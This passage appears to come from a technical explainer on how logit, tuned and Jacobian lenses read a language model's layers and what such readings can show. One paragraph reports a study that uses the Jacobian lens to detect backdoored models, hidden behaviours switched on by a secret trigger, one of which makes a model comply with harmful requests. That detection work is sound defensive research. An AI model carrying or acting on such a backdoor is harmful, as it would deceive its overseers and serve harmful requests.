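| 28 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At layer 20, copying outweighs recall, so the lens ranks "London" above "Paris" when the prompt mentions London. By layer 28, recall is stronger and "Paris" leads in both versions of the prompt. A table for the original prompt alone would not have shown this change, because "Paris" is ahead of "London" there at all three layers.

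The calculation assumes that the two effects add up and that the model copies both cities equally readily. Neither assumption will be exactly true, so it's worth trying several replacement cities. If the model has heads that suppress copies, c measures only what is left after suppression and may understate how much copying took place. The copying may also have happened before the first layer where the two columns differ, since that is only the first layer where the change is visible in the lens.

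The test fails if the answer still appears elsewhere in the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found that in 62.3 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts in Ortu and colleagues' data, the subject itself contained the true answer, as in product names that begin with the maker's name. A researcher who removed "Microsoft" from the first sentence but left "Microsoft Office 2007" in the second could mistake copying for recall.

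This probably happened with GPT-2. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the same heads' attention by ten in the original prompts, the model gave the true answer in 71 per cent of the prompts that leaked it, but only 23 per cent of the others.

Replacing a word can also change the topic. A mention of Paris might make facts about France easier to recall, and this would look like copying in the test. Dahiya and Blondin mostly avoided this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged and altering only what the copying heads read at the name's first mention, where they substituted the other name from the sentence. In all four models they tested, the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name, which is much stronger evidence of copying than changing the prompt can give. However, their method requires identifying the copying heads first, whereas anyone with a logit-lens tool can swap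 a word in the prompt.

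## How the choice of readout changes the prediction

Different lenses can produce different words from the same residual-stream vector because they measure different things. The logit lens shows what the model would predict if its remaining layers added nothing. A tuned lens predicts the model's final output from the vector. The Jacobian lens shows which words the vector tends to make the model output, at the same position or a later one, averaged over many texts.

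### Where the logit lens goes wrong

Training fits the unembedding to last-layer vectors, but the logit lens applies it to vectors from much earlier layers. Belrose and colleagues describe several ways this can fail.

The logit lens sets the later layers' additions to zero, which may be far from their average. Suppose the last ten layers add roughly the same vector in every text. The unembedding was trained on inputs that include this vector, so without it the lens's prediction may be meaningless.

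Layers can also represent the same information in different directions, which researchers call representational drift. Belrose and colleagues measured this by comparing the covariance of the residual stream between pairs of layers in Pythia 12B. Two dimensions that appear at layer 4 vary so much that they dominated the comparison. With those two removed, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got farther apart. The last layer often differed sharply from the ones just before it, which is a particular problem for a lens that uses the last layer's readout.

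Another problem is bias towards certain tokens. An unbiased lens gives each token the same average probability over a large set of texts as the model's output does. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the lens's averages and the model's was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives the model's likely tokens a sixteenth of the probability they should have. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure, although Pythia 12B is 75 times larger.

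Bias makes it risky to read a column as a record of how the model's prediction changed across layers. If the lens at layer 15 gives "the" far too little probability in every text, the probability of "the" will rise through the later layers in almost every column. The rise is then weak evidence of what those layers computed for a particular text.

The logit lens hardly works in some models. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried a version that skips only the layers between the one being read and the model's last layer, which it still applies. This helped a little, but in one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B it still gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM, the lens often gives the current token such a high probability that a reader could conclude that the model is repeating its input.

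### How a tuned lens works

A tuned lens corrects the vector before unembedding it:

softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_i^ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ can turn directions that layer ℓ uses into the ones that the unembedding expects, and the constant b_ℓ can stand in for the average of what later layers add. Each layer has its own A_ℓ and b_ℓ. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only these numbers, to minimize the average of

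KL(p ‖ q_ℓ)

where p is the model's final output and q_ℓ is the lens reading at the same position. The target is the model's output and not the actual next token, so the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model lacks. If the model wrongly predicts a comma, the ideal reading is also a comma.

Belrose and colleagues started each map as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the same as a logit lens. They then trained it for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the trained lenses had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the text better at every depth. They also gave sensible predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo and BLOOM.

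A lens trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger for pairs of layers whose vectors varied less similarly (rank correlation −0.78), which fits the drift explanation. Lenses also worked on fine-tuned models. On conversations processed by Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself.

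A lens could predict well while relying on information that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens reading most, then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found. They removed each direction by replacing the vector's component along it with the average component. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model (rank correlation 0.89), and none had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

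Another experiment tested whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to a change in a layer's vector. In Pythia 160M, it replaced the vector's content along the layer's ten most important directions with content from another text. The change in the lens reading resembled the change in the model's output more closely at later layers. The resemblance was somewhat stronger for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

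### What the learned map can add

A tuned lens can show a token that the model has not yet computed at that layer, because the lens is trained only to predict the model's final output.

Consider the vector that enters the first layer, before attention has brought in any context. If the map could take any form, the best reading for a vector h would be an average over all the texts that produce h:

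q(v | h) = average of p(v | text)

In a model whose input vector depends only on the current token, the lens's prediction from that vector is an average over all texts with that token at that point. The lens is then effectively a table of which tokens usually follow which.

Suppose 70 per cent of the occurrences of "United" are in "United States", and the model's final probability for "States" is 0.9 in those texts and 0.01 in the rest. The best reading at the input is the average, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.63. The lens would show "States" at the position of "United" even in a report about Manchester United, where the model's final probability for "States" is 0.01. This prediction comes from the lens's learned map, because no layer has run yet. An actual tuned lens can only approximate a table of these averages, because its map is affine, but common word pairs are among the easiest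 patterns to learn.

The causal tests don't rule this out. Removing the direction for "United" would change both the lens reading and the model's output, so a lens that had only learned word pairs could pass the first test. A more direct check is to keep the current token and change the words before it. A reading that stays the same in every context probably comes from the current token alone.

### Early predictions in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2

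This objection affects how we should interpret *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. For that paper, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and counted how often the lens's top token at each layer matched the model's final prediction. At layer 1, they matched at about 20 per cent of positions according to the paper's introduction, or 28 to 33 per cent according to its detailed results.

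The researchers divide the layers into three phases:

| Phase | Average share of depth | Trained lens ranks final prediction first | Logit lens ranks it first | Proposed interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | Rises from about 20% to 35% | About 1% | Layers add several candidate tokens, overlapping in the same vector |
| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3–10% | Layers raise one candidate above the others |
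| Focal Convergence | 21% | Continues to rise | 30–50% | Layers write the winner along the unembedding's directions |

They found the boundaries by examining the trained maps, without using these percentages. For each layer, they identified the directions the map's correction acts on most strongly, then measured how similar these directions were from one layer to the next. The similarity rose, stayed roughly level and then fell. In deeper models the middle phase was longer, while the other two took up nearly the same number of layers as in shallower models. They conclude that deeper models use most of their extra layers to choose between candidates.

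The number of dimensions the residual stream effectively uses grew in the first phase and then levelled off in most of the models. In the last phase, the layers' updates became up to ten times larger and used fewer directions. This fits the idea that the final layers write the prediction in a form that the logit lens can read.

The early matches are harder to interpret. The layer-1 lens's output must depend on the vector, because a lens that gave the same answer everywhere could match 20 per cent of positions only if one token were the final prediction at a fifth of them. But it may depend on little more than the current token. Pal and colleagues' token-pair baseline for GPT-J did about as well on the second token. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but it shows that token pairs alone can produce a figure of this size.

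Word pairs are a less likely explanation for the later rise to 56 per cent, because every layer's lens can learn them. That rise suggests the layers add information about the final prediction long before the logit lens shows it. It doesn't show that the layers choose between candidates in the way the phase names imply. Lombardo and colleagues describe their evidence for the phases as correlational and recommend testing the phases by intervening on the model.

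### How the Jacobian lens works

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a lens that measures effects instead of learning to predict. They wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words, including ones it isn't about to output.

Suppose we add a small vector δ to the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vector at position i and, through attention, at later positions. For a small δ, the change at position j is approximately

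(∂h_j^L / ∂h_i^ℓ) · δ

where L is the last layer. The derivative is a square matrix called a Jacobian. It is zero for positions before i because of the causal mask. A single Jacobian describes one pair of positions in one text, so the researchers average over many:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_j^L / ∂h_i^ℓ over texts, positions i and positions j ≥ i

They then apply the model's usual last step:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_i^ℓ))

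In the residual stream, the final vector at position i is h_i^ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Its derivative with respect to h_i^ℓ is therefore the identity matrix plus the derivative of those additions. The logit lens uses only the identity matrix, while the Jacobian lens also includes how the later layers usually respond to h_i^ℓ.

The two-dimensional model from the discussion of residual layers shows the difference. In one version, layer 2 rotated the state by 90 degrees and layer 3 rotated it back. The state after layer 2 was (1.5, −1). The final state was (0, 3), which favours token B.

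| Lens | Calculation | Result | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Uses the state as it is | (1.5, −1) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Jacobian lens | Rotates the state back | (1, 1.5) | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Tuned lens | Rotates it back and adds (−1, 1.5) | (0, 3) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The Jacobian lens undoes the rotation, because the derivative of the later layers includes the reverse rotation. It leaves out the fixed amounts that layers 3 and 4 add, because a constant has a derivative of zero. It therefore gives the same reading as the logit lens does in the version without the rotation. An ideally trained tuned lens learns those fixed amounts too, so it gives the model's final answer two layers early.

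For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. They took derivatives of the second-to-last layer's vectors because including the last layer sometimes added noise. For each text, the calculation needs one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. Once J_ℓ has been computed, each reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

### Words the model might say later

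The average includes positions after i, so a Jacobian-lens cell can show a word that is not a prediction for the next position. Suppose the vector at "France" contains a direction that usually makes later positions more likely to output "Paris". The Jacobian lens could then show "Paris" above "France", even though the model's final layer predicts "is" there. Such a mismatch could be a sign of pre-caching.

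A word in a cell need not appear in the output. The lens shows what a vector tends to make the model say across many texts, and the current text may never call for that word. In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At the token "ook", part of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first at several layers. In the last few layers, the top-ranked word changed to "edly", the next token.

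Another experiment tested this tendency directly. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, added the lens's vector for a word such as "lightning" at the positions of the user's message, and asked what it detected. In most trials the model named the added concept. In the "lightning" example, it didn't output the word before the point in its reply where it named the concept, so the vector seems to have made the word available without forcing the model to output it.

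The later positions may not be essential, since versions of the lens that use only j = i led to similar overall conclusions. Those versions still average over many texts, including some where the concept leads to the word immediately.

### Evidence for the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses using six sets of prompts they wrote to require an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt required the model to identify the planet Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" lower down. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way up the layers.

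The Jacobian lens placed the intermediate concept among its top tokens more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worst, recovering almost none of the concepts on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. On prompts that require several steps of reasoning, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swapping one concept for another also changed the answer more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with the other lenses' directions, in models of three sizes.

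In a related experiment, the researchers extracted vectors for various concepts and split each into a combination of 16 Jacobian-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another item before it answered. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they used the combination for the swap, compared with 5 per cent when they used the remainder, scaled to the same size. The combination therefore seems to have most of the influence on what the model reports, despite being a small part of the vector.

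These results support Gurnee and colleagues' criticism that the tuned lens is correlational, meaning that it finds whatever goes with the final output and so tends to skip the steps in between. But the six sets of prompts test exactly what the Jacobian lens was designed to find. The order reverses when the lenses are compared on agreement with the model's next-token output. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The Jacobian lens is therefore a poor choice for measuring how early the final prediction becomes predictable.

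The researchers also found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_ℓ. When they removed it, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. Because b_ℓ is the same for every input, the tuned lens at those depths had mostly learned which tokens are common. The Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 lenses must have used more than a constant, because their match rate at layer 1 was higher. How much a tuned lens adds to early readings, and how, evidently varies between models.

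### Depth range and limits

Gurnee and colleagues consider the Jacobian lens most useful between about 38 and 92 per cent of a model's depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the lenses compare as follows:

| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 33% | Noise | Mostly the learned constant | Noise |
| 38–58% | Mostly noise | Eventual output | Begins to show intermediate concepts |
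| 62–92% | Begins to show intermediate concepts | Eventual output | Shows intermediate concepts |
| Last few layers | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction |

The noise in the first third may arise because the early layers don't yet contain concepts that the model could put into words, or because they contain them in a form that an average effect on the distant last layer doesn't capture.

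One experiment that didn't use the lens offers some support for the first explanation. Researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the residual stream followed those proportions. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the blend varied. Something in the model therefore changes at about the depth where the lens starts to work, although this doesn't show that the earlier layers lack such concepts.

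The lens also has limits within its useful range. It has one vector per vocabulary token, so a concept whose name takes several tokens appears in pieces, such as "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis". It lists concepts without their relations, so a reader can't tell from the list whether "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong together. At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top tokens and don't know whether they are noise or content they fail to recognize.

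To handle longer names, the researchers tried a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's vectors at the ends of passages that lead up to that word. This lens shows "blackmail" as a whole word. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, probably because it too relies on what usually comes before a word rather than on measured effects.

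A concept can also be missing from the lens output even when the model is using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage that called for an adjective next. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens readings for the passage. When they asked which part of speech would come next, related tokens appeared at three positions in the same passage. The lens seems to show the concepts the model is ready to name, which are only some of the concepts it uses.

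### Use by other researchers

Most of the evidence for the Jacobian lens comes from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic published code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts the lens for open models, so others can check it.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fitted the lens to Qwen3.5-4B with 300 passages from Wikipedia. They followed the published code, which differs slightly from the formula in that it sums over later positions instead of averaging, and skips the first 16 positions of each text because their vectors are unusual. Summing should make little difference. If all texts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, it only multiplies J_ℓ by a constant, which the normalization removes.

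The researchers used the Jacobian lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They compared the weights of a backdoored model with the original's, extracted the main directions of change at each layer, and checked how high each lens ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave that word a better median rank across the layers than the logit lens did. It rarely gave a better rank when they combined all the layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. When they used differences in activations instead of weights, the Jacobian lens helped with some backdoors but not with one that makes the model comply with harmful requests.

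A refined version, the J++-lens, improved results on the weight comparison in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobians separately for eight groups of similar vectors, then weights the groups so that the lens shows known intermediate steps in a set of practice questions. Fitting the weights to practice questions brings back some of the risk of a trained lens, though eight weights per layer leave little room to learn word pairs.

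This work by Petrowitsch and colleagues shows that outsiders can fit the lens to an open model and get useful readings from it. It does not repeat the original comparison, because they applied the lens to differences between two models rather than to one model's vectors on ordinary text. They also cite a study by Yan and colleagues, which found that most of the effect captured by the lens falls on nearby positions. If so, the words "for later" in a cell are usually for positions soon afterwards.

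### What a list of words leaves out

Every lens discussed here ends with a score for each vocabulary token, and most displays show only the highest. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives each step. They showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and required one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained probes to recover details of the picture from the computation that produced each answer.

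The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are typical:

| Source of information | Colour of the object in question (accuracy) | Its size (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores of "yes" and "no" at all layers | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Several dozen highest final scores | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Final scores of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
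| Guessing | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The two final scores that determine the answer contain almost no information about the object's colour. A few dozen scores reveal the colour as well as the residual stream does, even though the model only had to answer yes or no. The scores lose more information about the other objects in the picture. Much of what a lens table leaves out is therefore missing because the table shows only one token per cell, and looking further down the ranking can recover some of it.

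However, recovering the sphere's colour takes a trained probe, because a person reading the list wouldn't find it in small differences between the scores of unrelated words. The model may also hardly use what a probe can find, as with the rhyme information in Llama-3.1-70B.

Keeping some computation away from the unembedding's directions may also benefit the model. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 small, unembedded what each layer's attention and feed-forward parts added, and measured the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final scores. At 0 degrees, an addition supports the final output, and at 90 degrees it neither supports nor opposes it. Attention's additions stayed between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. The feed-forward additions stayed near 85 degrees for most of the network and fell to about 55 at the end. On average,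 the final prediction ranked first and stayed there from around layer 9, but at 39 per cent of positions this happened only at the last layer.

Oskin's explanation is that attention mixes vectors from different positions, so if those vectors pointed along the unembedding's directions, each position's prediction would blur into its neighbours'. To test this, he took the vectors that attention passes on and rotated them towards the unembedding's directions. Rotating them by 10 degrees raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of mixing it with others, the two rotations did about equal damage. This is good evidence that the mixing causes the extra harm, at least for small rotations. At 40 degrees the ratio fell to 16, because a rotation that large damages the model in any direction.

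These models have 50,257 token vectors in a space of 768 dimensions, so almost any direction will change some token's score. The paper's description of the working directions as ones that the unembedding throws away is therefore too strong. The measurements show that the early additions contribute little to the eventual prediction, but they may still raise other tokens' scores, which could explain some of the odd words in logit-lens tables.

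Oskin also tested whether the last layers rotate this earlier work towards the unembedding or add the answer separately. The best-fitting rotation explained only 38 per cent of the change, and most of the final state was new content. In these models, an early tuned-lens reading of the right answer would therefore be a forecast of content that the model had not yet added to its state. The models are small, so larger ones may behave differently, and the averages cover only the five of nine training runs that succeeded.

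Given these differences, a lens table is much easier to interpret if it names the lens that produced it:

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The layer already uses the unembedding's directions, and leaving out later additions does little harm | An affine map of the vector can forecast the final output | A vector's average effect across many texts is a good guide to its effect in this one |
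| What it learns from data | Nothing | A matrix and a constant for each layer, trained to match the final output | No trained parameters, but one matrix of averaged derivatives for each layer |
| What it measures | The prediction if the remaining layers added nothing | How well the vector predicts the final output | Which words the vector tends to promote, at this position or later |
| Likely misreading | Taking an unreadable cell as a sign that the layer contains no prediction | Taking a forecast as something the model has already worked out | Taking a word the model could say as its next-token prediction |

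## What a layerwise prediction can be used to claim

If a lens shows "Paris" at layer 20, this establishes only that "Paris" is the lens's top-ranked token at that layer. A reader needs more evidence to conclude that the vector there contains information about Paris, that later layers use this information, or that the model will output "Paris".

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The token can be decoded from this layer | A readout that recovers it from new texts more often than a baseline does |
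| The token ranks first at this layer | The reading itself, with the name of the lens |
| Later computation uses it | An experiment that changes the vector and changes the later results in the expected way |
| The model will output it | The last layer's prediction at that position, or a record of how often such readings last until the end |

Claims lower in the table are bolder, but they can be true even when a more modest claim above them is false. A model can use information that the lens ranks far from first. It can also output a token that no earlier layer had settled on, as Oskin's small models often did.

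### Checking one cell

Lincroft and colleagues show a logit-lens cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, in the column above "Tower", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. Before drawing conclusions from "France", a reader can compare it with five things, in this order:

1. **The current token.** This is "Tower", so the cell isn't repeating its input. If the two matched, the vector might simply still resemble the token that entered the model.
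2. **The actual next token.** The prompt continues with "is", so "France" isn't a correct prediction of the text. A match would have been a real prediction, because the causal mask hides the next token.
3. **The final prediction at the same position.** If the top cell of the column also shows "France", layer 20 already has the model's output. If it shows "is", later layers replaced "France" with something else.
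4. **Earlier tokens.** "France" doesn't occur to the left of "Tower", so attention can't have copied it. If it did occur there, the reader would need to change the earlier mention and run the model again.
5. **Tokens that the lens favours on any text.** The reader can run the same lens at layer 20 on several thousand positions of unrelated text and count how often "France" comes first. If it does so once in 10,000 cells, the reading is specific to this prompt. If it does so once in 20, the reading means little.

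"France" doesn't match in the first two comparisons or in the fourth. If it's also rare in unrelated text, the most likely explanation is that the model associates the Eiffel Tower with France. A simple check would be to change "Eiffel" to "Tokyo", since we would then expect "Japan". Even a clear result would show only that the association is readable at layer 20, and the later layers might not use it.

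### Testing whether later layers use it

Activation patching, the method from the rhyme and family-story experiments, can test this by copying a vector from one run of the model into another. Lincroft and colleagues copied the vector from the "Tower" cell into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Something in that vector must affect later computation. The top-ranked token was a poor guide to the effect, because the lens ranked "France" above "Paris".

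Patching often changes the scores without changing the answer, so researchers also measure partial effects. The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses a formula that suits this example too. Let D be the final score of "Paris" minus the final score of "Rome":

share transferred = (D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum)

Suppose D is 6 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −5 for the Colosseum prompt, in a model with 80 layers. Patching at different places might then give these made-up results:

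| Position of the copied vector | Layer | D after patching | Share transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the landmark's name | 20 | 3.8 | 0.80 |
| Last token of the landmark's name | 60 | −4.45 | 0.05 |
| "is" | 20 | −5 | 0 |
| Final "of" | 20 | −4.45 | 0.05 |
| Final "of" | 60 | 5.45 | 0.95 |

At layer 20, the landmark's name carries most of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. By layer 60, attention has moved that information to the final position, so a change at the name has little effect on the answer. A negative share would mean the copied vector pushed the answer towards "Rome".

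A patch replaces the whole vector, so it can't show which part mattered. To test the part that the lens displays as "Paris", a researcher can remove (ablate) only the vector's component along w_Paris, the unembedding vector for "Paris". Replacing the component with its average over many texts is usually safer than setting it to zero, because later layers may never have received a zero there in training.

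Ablating a component at the final position changes the output even if no later layer uses it, because the residual stream carries it straight to the unembedding. Suppose w_Paris has length 1 and the vector at the final "of" has a component of 2 along it. Ignoring normalization, setting that component to zero directly lowers the final score of "Paris" by 2. If the score falls by 5, the later layers' response accounts for the other 3. If it falls by only 0.5, their response offset 1.5 of the direct drop.

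This complication doesn't arise at earlier positions, because only attention can carry a change from "Tower" to the end of the prompt. In either case, the researcher should also remove a random direction of the same size to see how much damage any change of that size does.

If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not use the removed information, or it may have a second copy at another position.

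### English words during translation

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known uses of the logit lens, examined whether Llama-2 works internally in English when handling other languages. English made up 89.7 per cent of the model's training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent.

They wrote prompts with only one sensible next word. In the translation task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), to translate. In other tasks, it repeated a Chinese word or filled a gap in a Chinese sentence. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could read each version's probability at every layer. The results cover 353 translation prompts and 139 prompts for each of the other tasks, in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

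In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither version had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while the Chinese word took over near the end. For translation in the largest model, the pattern was:

| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
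| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely a reading spreads its probability. Equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits, so the early readings are close to uniform. Token energy measures how closely a vector h lines up with the unembedding vectors of the vocabulary:

energy² = (average squared cosine between h and the token vectors) / (average squared cosine between pairs of token vectors)

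The readings are consistent with at least two explanations. The model might translate "fleur" into the English word "flower" and then translate that into Chinese. Or its middle layers might represent the idea of a flower in a form closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. A general bias of the lens towards English tokens could help explain why the English word ranks above the Chinese one, but not why that English word is the right translation.

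Wendler and colleagues prefer the second explanation and describe the middle layers as a "concept space" that is biased towards English. They cite the low token energy, which means that most of the vector lies in directions with little effect on token scores. Those directions could hold an abstract concept, but they could also hold context and instructions if the model did go through English words. The token-energy measurements are therefore consistent with both explanations.

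The repetition task gives another reason for caution. The probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word or faster, while in most other languages the English word still came first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian words. The researchers suspect that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own token for a word.

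Their choice of lens mattered too, because a tuned lens would tend to show the Chinese word early and hide the English one.

### Patching the translation

None of these readings shows what later layers use. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly by activation patching in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. One prompt asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and another for "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts with different words.

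| Layer of the copied vector | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| From about 16 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied vector changes the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model therefore determines the output language at the last position a few layers before it brings in the concept. This doesn't fit a simple version of the pivot story, in which the model finds an English answer and then chooses the output language. The order may depend on the task. According to Dumas and colleagues, parallel work by Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

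In a second experiment, they averaged the vectors for one concept over prompts in several input languages and patched in the average. This improved the model's translations. If each vector represented a word of one language, the average should have been a confusing mixture. The main results also held in six other models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

This is strong evidence that the model uses information about a concept that its input languages share. It's weaker evidence against English as a pivot, because averaging would preserve the English word if the vectors for French, German and Russian inputs all contained it. A more direct test would remove only the direction for "flower" in the layers where English leads, and check whether this lowers the Chinese word's probability more than removing a similar but unrelated direction does.

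### Correct counts and wrong answers

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes a stronger claim about how models use the information in their layers. It reports that models often compute the right answer to a letter-counting question and then suppress it in their last layers.

The prompts took forms such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3. On 10,000 prompts, the models did only about as well as guessing, which would be right 33 per cent of the time. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

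The researchers then trained linear probes to recover the count from the residual stream. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate at most layers, including when the model's answer was wrong. No word appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes couldn't have memorized each word's count. The count was somewhat less decodable at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer; accuracy there stayed below 80 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B.

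The evidence for suppression comes mainly from the logit lens. For about 100 wrong answers, the researchers tracked the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the correct one. The gap grew most in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-3B and in the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B, where the feed-forward part alone added about 7.5 percentage points.

This gap can grow without any suppression:

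| Reading | Probability of "1" (the model's answer) | Probability of "2" (correct) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last layer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| After the last layer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In this made-up example, the correct answer gains probability, but the wrong answer gains more, so the gap between them widens. The choice of prompts also affects the gap. If the set includes only prompts the model answered wrongly, the gap must be positive at the final layer. Early readings usually give every number a small probability, so the gap usually has to grow. Where it grows is more informative, and suggests that the last layers push the model towards its default answer. For Qwen, a preference for "1" would lower the score of "2" when "2" is right, but would help when "1" is right.

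The researchers also tried patching, in which they altered the word, the letter or both, then restored vectors from the original prompt. No single attention head restored much of the correct answer, and most effects were below 5 per cent. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had an effect of minus 10 to 15 per cent, so it worked against the correct answer. This is causal evidence of suppression, but only for one head and only on prompts where the model already favoured the correct answer.

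The study therefore shows that the count is present, and gives some evidence that late layers suppress it. It doesn't show that the model had selected the right answer before the last layers. To test that on the failed prompts, a researcher could replace the last feed-forward output with its average. If accuracy then rose well above 33 per cent, suppression would convincingly explain the errors.

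### A layer where the model decides

The claim that a model has committed to an answer is stronger still, because it means that later layers no longer change the answer. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) report that models select their answers to multiple-choice questions at one particular layer.

They gave four chat models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with four options per question, and used the logit lens to rank the letters A to D at every layer. The hard decision layer is the one where the model's eventual answer improves most in average rank. A random order would give an average rank of 2.5. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, they found:

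| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank of the eventual answer, before → at this layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

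Some layer in every model must have the largest improvement, so the interesting findings are the size of that jump and where it occurs. Its position barely varied between datasets. The main exception was Llama, where it moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on the hardest dataset.

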